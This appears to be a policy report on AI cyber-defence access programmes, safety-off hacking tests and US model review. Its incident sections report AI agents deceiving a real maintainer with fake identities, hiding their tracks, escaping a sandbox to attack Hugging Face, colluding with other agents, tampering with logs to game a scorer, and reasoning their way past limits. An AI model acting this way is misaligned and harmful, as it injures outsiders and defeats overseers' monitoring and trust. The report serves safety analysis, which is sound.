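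OpenAI has reported many more fixes, though for a different kind of work. By April 2026 its Codex Security tool, which watches a customer's code and proposes repairs, had contributed to more than 3,000 fixes of critical and high-severity flaws, according to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). OpenAI did not say how many flaws the tool had found, so the share that got fixed is unknown. But its customers, like Mozilla, were searching code they could change themselves. The head start seems to work best when defenders can do that, and worst when a company with a powerful model sends reports to volunteers.

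Two other figures in Garrity's analysis are harder to interpret. Attackers have exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws, which he takes as a sign that the danger was oversold. It could equally mean that defenders fixed the flaws before attackers could exploit them. The number of findings marked as duplicates also rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November. Garrity had warned that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to find and fix the same flaw. If that explains the increase, other people fixed some flaws without Anthropic's help, but they can also already find what Mythos finds.

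Even when defenders patch promptly, the next model finds flaws that the last one missed. Six months after Mozilla's repairs, OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in Firefox. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) also reports working exploits for 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers. An earlier study with GPT-5.6 Sol had produced 166, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). Developers therefore have to renew defenders' head start with each generation of models, and defenders have to patch again each time.

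### Trusted Access for Cyber

By contrast, OpenAI began with a programme that anyone could apply to join, Trusted Access for Cyber, which it launched in February 2026. Individuals who passed an automated identity check got existing models with fewer interruptions on security work, and a limited set of organisations could get more permissive models. The check involved a photo of a government-issued ID, which the company Persona processed, according to the programmer and blogger Willison (2026).

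In April OpenAI announced that it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and added higher tiers for people willing to prove that they worked in security. The highest tier got GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refused fewer requests and could analyse compiled software without its source code. Defenders need this ability to examine suspected malware, because they rarely have the source code. OpenAI also extended the programme to government agencies and to allies in the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

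GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in May as a limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI explained that vetted users of the ordinary GPT-5.5 still could not get help with stealing passwords, hiding inside a network, deploying malware or attacking other people's systems. From June, OpenAI required individuals using the most permissive models to turn on stronger login protection, and from September it required a hardware security key for every individual account. Approved users sign legal statements about how they will use the model, and OpenAI monitors their use.

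Monitoring can conflict with a customer's own privacy rules. Some businesses use OpenAI's models under an agreement that OpenAI keeps no record of their requests. OpenAI warned in April that these customers might face limits on the permissive models, because it could see little of what they did. A company with strict rules about confidential code may have to choose between those rules and the permissive models.

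The programme is now called Daybreak and has the Blue and Red tiers described earlier. GPT-6 Cyber, released on November 5, is OpenAI's first security model to reach the "Critical" level on its own scale of hacking ability. OpenAI first gave it to a small number of approved Red customers and planned to extend it to the rest over the following weeks. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to stay within the limits a researcher sets. OpenAI also widened early testing of GPT-6 Astra for defensive work through the Blue tier.

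### Google's Fairwind Program

Google later launched the Fairwind Program, in September 2026, for a "trusted group" of Google Cloud customers, government agencies and security companies (*Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*). Some of these partners get a Gemini model built for security work, which they can run inside CodeMender, Google's tool for finding and repairing flaws.

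Google first promoted a small, cheap model that could scan a large body of code repeatedly, but soon added its most capable model, Gemini 4 Argon. Zorz (2026), in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*, reported on October 1 that trusted defenders got Argon without its cyber guardrails before developers, businesses or consumers could use it at all. This release followed the argument for giving defenders a head start more closely than OpenAI's usual practice does, because many of the models OpenAI offers defenders are already on general sale.

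| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme | Project Glasswing, Cyber Verification Program | Daybreak, which began as Trusted Access for Cyber | Fairwind Program |
| Start | April 2026 | February 2026 | September 2026 |
| Who can get in | About 200 chosen organisations by June, then others that pass verification | Individuals and organisations that pass checks on identity and purpose | A selected group of Cloud customers, agencies and security companies |
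| Strongest version for defenders, late 2026 | Mythos 5.2 | GPT-6 Cyber, for selected customers first | Gemini 4 Argon without cyber guardrails |

### A small chosen group or wide verified access

In April the two older programmes reflected a disagreement over how widely to share their models. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's expansion with Anthropic's programme of roughly 40 organisations. Anthropic considered its model too dangerous for wide release. OpenAI replied, without naming Anthropic, that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

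Access is easier to control when the group is small. Anthropic can examine 50 organisations one by one, set security conditions for each and notice when one behaves oddly. OpenAI cannot do that for thousands of individuals, so it relies on automated checks. These verify identity, which deters some criminals and helps the police investigate afterwards, but someone who passes them may still have bad intentions.

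An attack is legitimate only if the system's owner agreed to it, and neither method gives the model a reliable way to tell. A penetration tester under contract and a criminal hacker can type the same request against the same address. OpenAI therefore depends on the user's signed statement and on monitoring, and either may fail to stop the first attack.

Wide access covers far more software than narrow access. Starting with fifty large organisations is sensible because they can protect products that billions of people use, but most of the world's code belongs to others. Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools, about a thousand times as many as Glasswing had in June.

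The wide design is also fairer, at least for ordinary defensive work. An independent researcher can apply to OpenAI and provide an ID, but can't meet a requirement to be a company whose failure would affect 100 million people. The difference is smaller for the most capable tools. Willison pointed out in April that OpenAI's best security tools still required a separate application, and GPT-6 Cyber began with a group that OpenAI selected.

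By November the two companies' approaches had become more similar. Anthropic had opened Mythos to organisations that apply, and OpenAI was reserving its strongest model for a few users. Both now give many people a slightly less restricted model and a few people a very permissive one. This is probably the right arrangement, because most defenders can work with the more restricted of the two, and a misused account does less damage with that model.

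### Who gets left out

Critics can still object to how the developers choose. Anthropic's launch announcement gave no criterion beyond building or maintaining critical software. The June expansion added the test of catastrophic harm, but a hospital network or water company that Anthropic passed over would struggle to learn why. OpenAI promises "clear, objective criteria", and its application form asks for details of the organisation and its professional use of the model, but the form gives much less detail about how OpenAI weighs the answers. Publishing every rule would help impostors prepare a convincing application, so it is fair to keep some of the checks secret. A company could still give reasons to those it rejects or let them appeal.

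Early access also has commercial effects. CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, and having a model that their smaller competitors lack helps them sell more. Axios has called Anthropic and OpenAI "cybersecurity's kingmakers". The developers also have money at stake. The research firm Gartner expects spending on AI cybersecurity to reach $51.3 billion in 2026, nearly double the year before, and Shao describes security as an important part of OpenAI's plan to sell more to businesses. A week after OpenAI expanded a rival programme, its chief executive, Sam Altman, dismissed Anthropic's promotion of Mythos as "fear-based marketing".

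The head-start argument could still be right, but outsiders should want evidence beyond the developers' own counts of flaws. Garrity's audit is valuable because it provides such evidence, even though his employer sells information about vulnerabilities.

Developers have responded to the complaint about small defenders with money and intermediaries. Anthropic started a $35 million fund in August to help secure open-source software. OpenAI has given free security scanning to more than 1,000 open-source projects, and its *Daybreak* advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders. Credits pay for computing time, but a maintainer with no time to review reports may need a second maintainer more.

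OpenAI also lets security companies use the models for their customers. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) lists partners such as Accenture, IBM, Sophos and Cloudflare. The partner runs the model, agrees with the customer on what it may test, and reviews the findings before anyone acts on them. The customer never gets the model. Small businesses get skilled help, and OpenAI has fewer accounts to watch. But the businesses have to buy that help from an approved company, which adds to the approved companies' advantage over competitors.

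Foreign agencies have had more trouble keeping access. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lost its access after a US export order in June, while some early testers, including Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos, kept theirs (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*). Anthropic had added partners in more than 15 countries that month and said it intended to include more. An agency that plans its defences around an American model now has to consider that the US government may cut off its access, whatever the developer wants.

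### Leaks and misuse

The first reported leak happened on the day Anthropic announced Glasswing, when a handful of people in a private Discord chat gained access to Mythos Preview, according to a Bloomberg report retold by Quiroz-Gutierrez. One of them worked for a contractor of Anthropic's. The group guessed the model's web address using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had earlier taken from the AI training company Mercor. The group used the model continuously and still had access when Bloomberg published its report, about two weeks after the announcement.

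Bloomberg reported that the group had not used the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems. It had found no evidence that its core systems were affected, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

The case counts against the idea that a short list of partners keeps a model contained. It reveals little about whether Anthropic chose its Glasswing partners well, because the intruders came in through a supplier. David Lindner, head of information security at Contrast Security, thought a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people probably had access across the partner companies. He also concluded that China must already have the model, but the only evidence he offered was how easily the Discord group had succeeded.

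Invented figures illustrate his first point. Suppose each partner organisation independently has a 1% chance per year of letting an outsider in. With 50 partners, the chance of at least one such leak in a year is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. With 200 partners, it is about 87%. A developer that gives thousands of users access should therefore plan for leaks.

The harm from a leak depends on what gets out and for how long. Defenders, like most outside testers, never receive the model's weights, so the developer can cut off an intruder once it notices the intrusion. Detecting intruders is therefore at least as important as choosing who gets access, and two weeks of undetected use would be enough to find many security flaws.

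OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*, the current application form, states that the vetting checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and that OpenAI relies on them in combination with its other safeguards. In August the company acknowledged that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risk from both misuse and their own misaligned behaviour. It advised customers to run these models in isolated environments, away from the open internet and sensitive systems, and to specify exactly which systems the models may access.

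## What has gone wrong in tests with safeguards off?

In late July 2026, UK AISI chose to test models with their cyber classifiers off and with access to the open internet, a combination that OpenAI now advises its customers to avoid. Between July 25 and 28, some of the agents (models working through a long task on their own) acted against real people and organisations that had no part in the test.

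The exercise compared a new cyber range with an existing one. In each of 122 runs, one of seven models searched a simulated network for a protected piece of data. AISI later counted 19 actions that went beyond the limits of the test, spread over 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their combined 44 runs.

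### What the agents did

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a public open-source project. This was an attempted supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software the target relies on. The model researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a real maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity.

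It also sent real people messages and files, some of them harmful, and planted hidden instructions for other AI systems. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found these messages and reused accounts the first agent had left behind.

Because of that reuse, the nine runs were not independent decisions, and the 21% rate they imply for Mythos 5 is rough. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to one sustained effort by a single agent. The lack of incidents in the other five models is also weak evidence, since they averaged fewer than nine runs each. A model that misbehaved in a fifth of its runs would have no incidents in nine runs about 13% of the time.

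AISI found no resulting harm, though some actions had limited effects on real systems. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it opened it only inside an isolated environment. The test's containment should have stopped the code, but a volunteer who had never heard of the test stopped it instead. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

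### Detection and response

On the morning of July 28, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found the code it had submitted. Within an hour of the alert they had stopped every run and isolated the machines. They also cut off internal access to the most capable models.

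The response was fast, but the alert came late, as the behaviour had begun on July 25. The alert came from general security monitoring, and AISI had no system for monitoring the runs in real time. An agent that had not used Tor might have continued for longer.

AISI then worked with GitHub, the site that hosts the project, to remove what the agent had left and notify the users it had contacted. AISI published its account on August 4. It scanned about 40,000 transcripts of past tests for earlier cases, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

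According to CyberScoop, AISI stressed that no model had escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment that separates a test from other systems. The agents used access AISI had given them, so the problem lay more in its planning than in its engineering.

### What each cause explains

Nothing blocked the attack because the classifiers were off. Anthropic checked its classifiers against transcripts of separate incidents in its own tests and found that those on Fable 5 would have blocked all three of the main incidents. They would probably have stopped Mythos 5 in AISI's test too, but AISI would then have measured very little. The lack of classifiers cannot explain why one model attacked strangers while others under the same conditions did not.

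Internet access made the attack on real people possible. AISI had given the agents this access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier, weaker models, and admits that it did not revisit the decision quickly enough.

The instructions were also poor. AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to limit their internet use, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed to be told. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to conclude, wrongly, that it could not solve the task within the rules. But the behaviour also appeared in runs where the agent had everything it needed.

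In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident at UK AISI to separate these causes from the model's own conduct. During a long task, software periodically condenses a model's record of its work into a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its code, edited it and let the model continue. A simulator with no internet connection supplied the responses that would have come from GitHub and other services.

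The edits added evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test and that the internet was real. The researchers ran 25 trials at each of nine levels, from no edits to 16. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said the attack was out of scope and would harm someone when asked directly. Even after all 16, it continued the attack in every trial. When the researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25 trials.

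Evidence of harm therefore changed the model's answers but not its actions, while a direct order stopped it in 22 of 25 trials. The lack of such an order probably mattered a good deal. But an order would not have been a reliable safeguard, because it failed in three trials, and with only 25 trials the true failure rate could be as high as 31%. However, the replay began after the model had chosen its target, and a rule might have worked better in the original prompt than in a summary.

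Mythos 5 often claimed that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 kinds of invalid argument in models' answers about whether the maintainer was real, and Mythos 5 used them more than any other model. Its most common argument was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers keep such files. It sometimes treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the world was artificial.

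All the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that let the model carry on. The researchers call this a form of "motivated reasoning". Less capable Anthropic models made such arguments less often, so a general lack of ability does not explain them. The researchers hypothesise that training rewarded Mythos 5 for reaching conclusions that helped it finish tasks, but they had no access to the training data.

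Mythos 5 also reasoned that its target must be part of the exercise, because a responsible exercise would never depend on attacking a stranger. A tester's good reputation makes that excuse more plausible.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared on the same day in October as AISI's findings. AISI had already accepted that its own design choices partly enabled the behaviour, and Anthropic called its model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", as Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reported. Their shared account is more credible because each organisation made these admissions despite having a reason to blame the other. AISI is also giving the transcripts to METR for an independent review.

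### Whether other models would do the same

Järviniemi and colleagues next built 100 simulated hacking challenges and ran eight models on them with classifiers off. They measured how often each model tried to deliver harmful code to someone outside the challenge, and read its reasoning to see why it didn't try in the other cases.

| Model | Runs that attempted delivery | Main reason for not going ahead |
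|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, but Opus 5.5 mostly rejected the attack as out of bounds, while GPT-5.5 mostly expected it to fail. Opus 5.5 therefore deserves more trust, since a more capable model that reasoned the same way as GPT-5.5 might go ahead. OpenAI's models attempted delivery more often with each generation, rising from 0% of runs to 7% and then 32%.

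The Astra figure may not reflect how the model behaves when it treats its surroundings as real. In 89% of its runs, its reasoning correctly described the results it was getting as fabricated. Testers still cannot dismiss an attack just because the model called its target fake, because Astra's attacks broke the rules of the exercise and Mythos 5 had wrongly called a real person simulated.

Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5, and the two organisations disagree about why, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). One explanation is better training. Anthropic found some evidence for this in September, when adding more alignment exercises to a model's training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. The other explanation is that the newer models recognise when someone is testing their behaviour. Mythos 5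 raised the possibility that it was being tested in only 2% of its runs, while the newer Claude models did so far more often. AISI says it cannot tell the two explanations apart.

Anthropic's simulations are a further reason not to rely on the low figures. Anthropic based a challenge on one of its own incidents and made it solvable only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. These two newer models had attempted delivery in 1% of AISI's runs or fewer. The two tests counted different actions, but the gap suggests that a model's rate in one scenario is a poor guide to its rate in another.

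### Anthropic's four incidents

On July 30, five days before AISI's disclosure, Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into real systems in three incidents during its own cybersecurity tests. It found a fourth incident in August. An outside partner had built all the tests. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. The cyber safeguards were off on purpose, as is standard for such tests.

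The most serious incident again involved Mythos 5, which published a malicious package in the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, copied user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into outsiders' accounts and stopped after identifying the accounts as real. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026 when it could not abort its task.

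These incidents did more damage than AISI's, but the models' behavior was in some ways less alarming. The models did not cooperate with other agents or try to hide what they had done, whereas Mythos 5 did both in AISI's test.

The models also failed in different ways. Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but assumed it was a permitted target. It went ahead much less often when Anthropic replayed the test with hints that nobody had authorised the attack, so clearer instructions might have prevented that incident. Mythos 5 kept attacking as the evidence of a real target grew, and stopped only when Anthropic made that evidence unambiguous. The research model stopped too, but probably by luck, because it carried on in most replays.

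Anthropic changed its explanation of the incidents as it learned more. In July it described them as closer to operational failures, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased and that it should not have inferred their beliefs from what they wrote. Early accounts from developers or testers therefore deserve some caution, even if the organisation is candid.

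### The attack on Hugging Face

The OpenAI incident was much larger. In July 2026, OpenAI was running GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. According to Paubox, OpenAI had intentionally reduced some safeguards and isolated the test environment. The models still found a way onto the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which they had identified as a likely source of information about the test.

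OpenAI let two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate at its offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in separate sandboxes. Within four hours, the agents found a cheat that worked across the whole test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it, and some tried to tamper with the logs.

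The agents coordinated on a message board that OpenAI had not sanctioned. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 agents took part in the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. The investigators concluded that the main aim was to learn how the scorer worked. They also found that 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed, so relying on the logs alone could have led to the wrong conclusion.

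METR took no payment, which helps its independence, but the investigation lasted only six days and OpenAI could redact the report. The investigators wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from the redactions they noted.

The six cases compare as follows:

| Test | Safeguards reduced on purpose? | Internet access intended? | Known effect on outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
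| UK AISI: Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | Yes | Attempts to deceive people, no known harm |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model | Yes | No | Break-in at Hugging Face |
| Anthropic: Mythos 5 | Yes | No | Malicious package on 15 systems, entry to a company database |
| Anthropic: Opus 4.7 | Yes | No | Stolen user data and deleted records |
| Anthropic: internal research model | Yes | No | Break-in to outside accounts |
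| Anthropic: early Opus 4.6 | Yes | No | Break-in to outside systems |

All six incidents involved reduced safeguards, but so did hacking tests that caused no trouble. It is more useful to compare how the agents got online. UK AISI connected its agents deliberately, Anthropic's partner connected them by mistake, and OpenAI's agents got out of their sandbox on their own. Refusing internet access would have prevented AISI's incident, and checking the configuration would have prevented Anthropic's. OpenAI needed a stronger sandbox. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite incidents at Meta and Google.

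### What the testers changed

UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. On October 1, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its testing, after making changes with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Agents no longer get internet access by default, and teams that want it must justify it. New monitoring tracks each run live and can flag or block actions that break the rules. AISI had also promised extra checks that each task can be solved within its limits.

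Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity testing of its models and had resumed it by the end of August, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*. Partners must now meet stricter requirements before they can run an unreleased model without its cyber safeguards. OpenAI introduced new sandboxing and alerts, in addition to the review of outside testing it had announced after the AISI incident.

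Live monitoring is probably the most valuable of these changes after isolation. When Anthropic ran its monitors on the transcripts of its three main incidents, the new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. Another set, which checks a model's reasoning afterwards for sabotage and recklessness, missed the Mythos 5 case because it too accepted the model's claim that it was in a simulation. Testers should therefore judge an agent by where its traffic goes and what it changes, whatever reasons it gives.

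Better-behaved models will help less than one might hope, because testers run them many times. If a model attempts an attack on outsiders in 1% of runs, as Opus 5 did in AISI's simulations, the chance of at least one attempt in 43 runs is 1 − 0.99⁴³, or about 35%. Mythos 5 made 43 runs in July. A misconfigured network is also likely to be open in every run. This supports AISI's position, which is now that a test environment must prevent harm regardless of how the model behaves (AISI, 2026).

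Perfect isolation is hard to achieve. In April 2026, AISI described an experiment in which it placed an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its own research platform. The agent did not escape, but it learned much more than its operators intended. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, it identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

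### What a sealed test can miss

Real attackers use the internet to look things up, download tools and contact people. A test range without internet access may make a model look weaker than it is because, like refusals, it keeps the model from showing all it can do. Testers can partly make up for this by putting copies of common tools and websites inside the range, but they have to guess in advance which ones an agent will need.

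Results published since the reforms suggest that the loss is tolerable for measuring ability. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on the institute's hardest range, a simulated company network with stronger security than "The Last Ones" and no planted way in. With cyber safeguards off, both Astra models solved it in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, and that its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

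If those runs had no internet access, the lack of it did not hide the Astra models' ability, but it could help explain GPT-5.6 Sol's failures. Success in a sealed range is good evidence that a model has an ability, although a model that fails there may still have it. The test was also limited because no defenders were watching the network and a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. That error affected only the score, but a similar mistake in a network setting could connect an agent to the outside world.

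Sealing has a bigger drawback when the aim is to learn how a model behaves. A model that recognises a simulation may attack because nobody can get hurt, which makes it look worse than it is. It may also look better than it is, if it recognises that its conduct is being tested and holds back. AISI left Astra out of its main replay results for the first reason, and is trying to make its simulations more convincing, which will become harder as models get better at detecting them.

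### Should these tests continue?

The best argument for stopping these tests is that they can affect people who never agreed to take part. The maintainer whom Mythos 5 tried to deceive had not consented, and neither had the customers whose records Opus 4.7 deleted. Researchers who experiment on people normally need their consent, and a government institute set up to reduce the risks of AI has a particular duty not to impose those risks on strangers. The Record reported that the incidents had raised questions about liability. Someone harmed by a test may also find it hard to learn who was responsible.

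The danger also grows as models become more capable. Mythos 5 failed in July partly because a maintainer was careful, and a more persuasive model might succeed against the same person. Critics can point out that OpenAI intended its environment to be isolated, so a promise to isolate the next test is only somewhat reassuring.

However, ending the tests would not end the use of these models. Vetted defenders run Mythos 5 on real systems in a configuration close to the one AISI tested, although AISI was right that the public cannot buy that configuration. Anthropic's own checks before release had not revealed how serious the problem was, so without outside tests, a customer might have been the first to discover it.

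Tests with safeguards off also give governments information they cannot easily get elsewhere. An institute that stopped testing in July would have missed the jump in ability from GPT-5.6 Sol to the Astra models.

These are good reasons to test without safeguards, but they do little to justify doing so on the open internet. Järviniemi and colleagues reproduced the attack in 60% of their simulated runs with Mythos 5, so testers could have discovered the behaviour without involving outsiders. AISI could reply that it knew what to simulate only because of the incident. That is a fair point about July, but it does not justify repeating the experiment now that testers know what to look for.

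It is better to keep testing in sealed ranges and allow a live connection only rarely, with a human or an independent monitor able to cut it at once. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quoted Anthropic's call for "a broader conversation about how to safely evaluate increasingly capable AI agents". According to The Decoder, METR has proposed something more concrete, that companies systematically log such incidents and that independent researchers investigate the worst ones or at least review the findings.

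Sealed testing of the strongest models is circular because testers need to know how well a model hacks before they can trust a sandbox to hold it, but they have to run the model in a sandbox to find out. AISI's SandboxEscapeBench, published in March 2026, partly gets around this by safely measuring whether agents can break out of a common type of sandbox. Testers could run it on early checkpoints and strengthen the isolation as scores rise. If a model escapes every sandbox they can build, they should stop testing it with safeguards off until they have a better one.

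## How does the US government review models before release?

Until June 2026, the US government saw unreleased models mainly through CAISI's voluntary agreements with developers. On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a second route, led by security agencies and limited to hacking. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a different law to force two of Anthropic's newest models offline, and developers have since had to interpret the order with that decision in mind.

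### What the order provides for

Section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave officials 60 days to build a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models and to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They had the same 60 days to design a voluntary framework through which developers could share such models. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA (the civilian cybersecurity agency) lead the work.

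The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. On a strict reading of the order, the director only sets the threshold, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads the order as also giving the director the final decision on each model. Developers will see the assessments only "as appropriate", so a company may never learn how close its model came to the threshold. Christopher Koopman, chief executive of the Abundance Institute, wrote in a post quoted by Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* that developers can decline the program but not the label.

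A developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", the organisations that get the model before the public. Under the order, this period ends with the release to partners, though news reports often describe it as the 30 days before public release. If a developer planned to give a model to partners on October 1 and to the public on October 20, the government could have it from September 1, seven weeks before the public.

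Thirty days is about 21 working days, close to the 20 that the EU Code treats as appropriate for most evaluations. Unlike the EU figure, which is a minimum, the American one is a maximum, so a developer could give the government its model two days before the partners got it and still comply with the order. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. Trump rejected that draft hours before a planned signing in May, and his adviser David Sacks called the shorter window "a game changer" because companies could comply without delaying their releases, Breaking Defense reported.

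The government and the developer choose the trusted partners together, to promote "secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure. The order gives no criteria for choosing them. Another section directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate, but it does not make them trusted partners.

Section 3 ends with a provision that it may not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. Officials therefore cannot cite Section 3 as authority for such requirements, but the provision does not ban them, and a later section preserves whatever powers agencies already have under other laws. The order also creates no right that a developer could enforce in court.

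The order does not specify which version of a model the developer must supply, and the version tested could decide the result. For example, an agency that ran its benchmark on the public Fable 5.1, with its classifiers on, might have placed it below the threshold even though the underlying model was far more capable.

The threshold is also based only on cyber ability. It would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon, so the government would have to rely on CAISI's agreements to test that model.

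### The restrictions of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of Project Glasswing partners on June 9. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, it received a Commerce Department directive to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic announced that it was disabling both models for every customer, since it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

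The department relied on export control law, which restricts the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described the directive as stretching that law to cover the mere use of a model, and reported doubts about whether the law reaches that far. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* described it as the first known use of export controls in this way.

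Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned in his letter to Anthropic that military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details. It later learned that the government had acted on a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

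The two explanations are consistent if the bypass gave outsiders the hacking ability of Mythos 5. Anthropic tested whether it did. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that older models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws, and that every model tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself and badly wanted the ban lifted. But Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook who reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research, said that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry believed the ban had any factual basis, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

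Officials could reply that the model had been public for only three days, so they could not yet know whether a narrow bypass would lead to a wider one. That might justify a short pause while experts checked, but it is a weaker reason for an 18-day ban, since Anthropic's comparison needed only the Amazon report and some models already on sale.

On June 25, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners. This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

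OpenAI complied the next day. About 20 companies got GPT-5.6 with the government's approval, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). But OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes them as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean only that OpenAI sent officials a list.

In the same announcement, OpenAI said it did not want this kind of process to become "the long-term default", because such a process keeps the best tools from users, developers, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. OpenAI had accepted the limit for now because it thought this was the surest way to a broad release within weeks.

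Also on June 26, Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for organisations listed in an annex to his letter, and for their foreign employees and Anthropic's. About 100 organisations regained access, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*. Fable 5 stayed offline, so the version with fewer safeguards returned before the one designed for the public. The department could vet a list of known organisations, but not hundreds of millions of ordinary customers.

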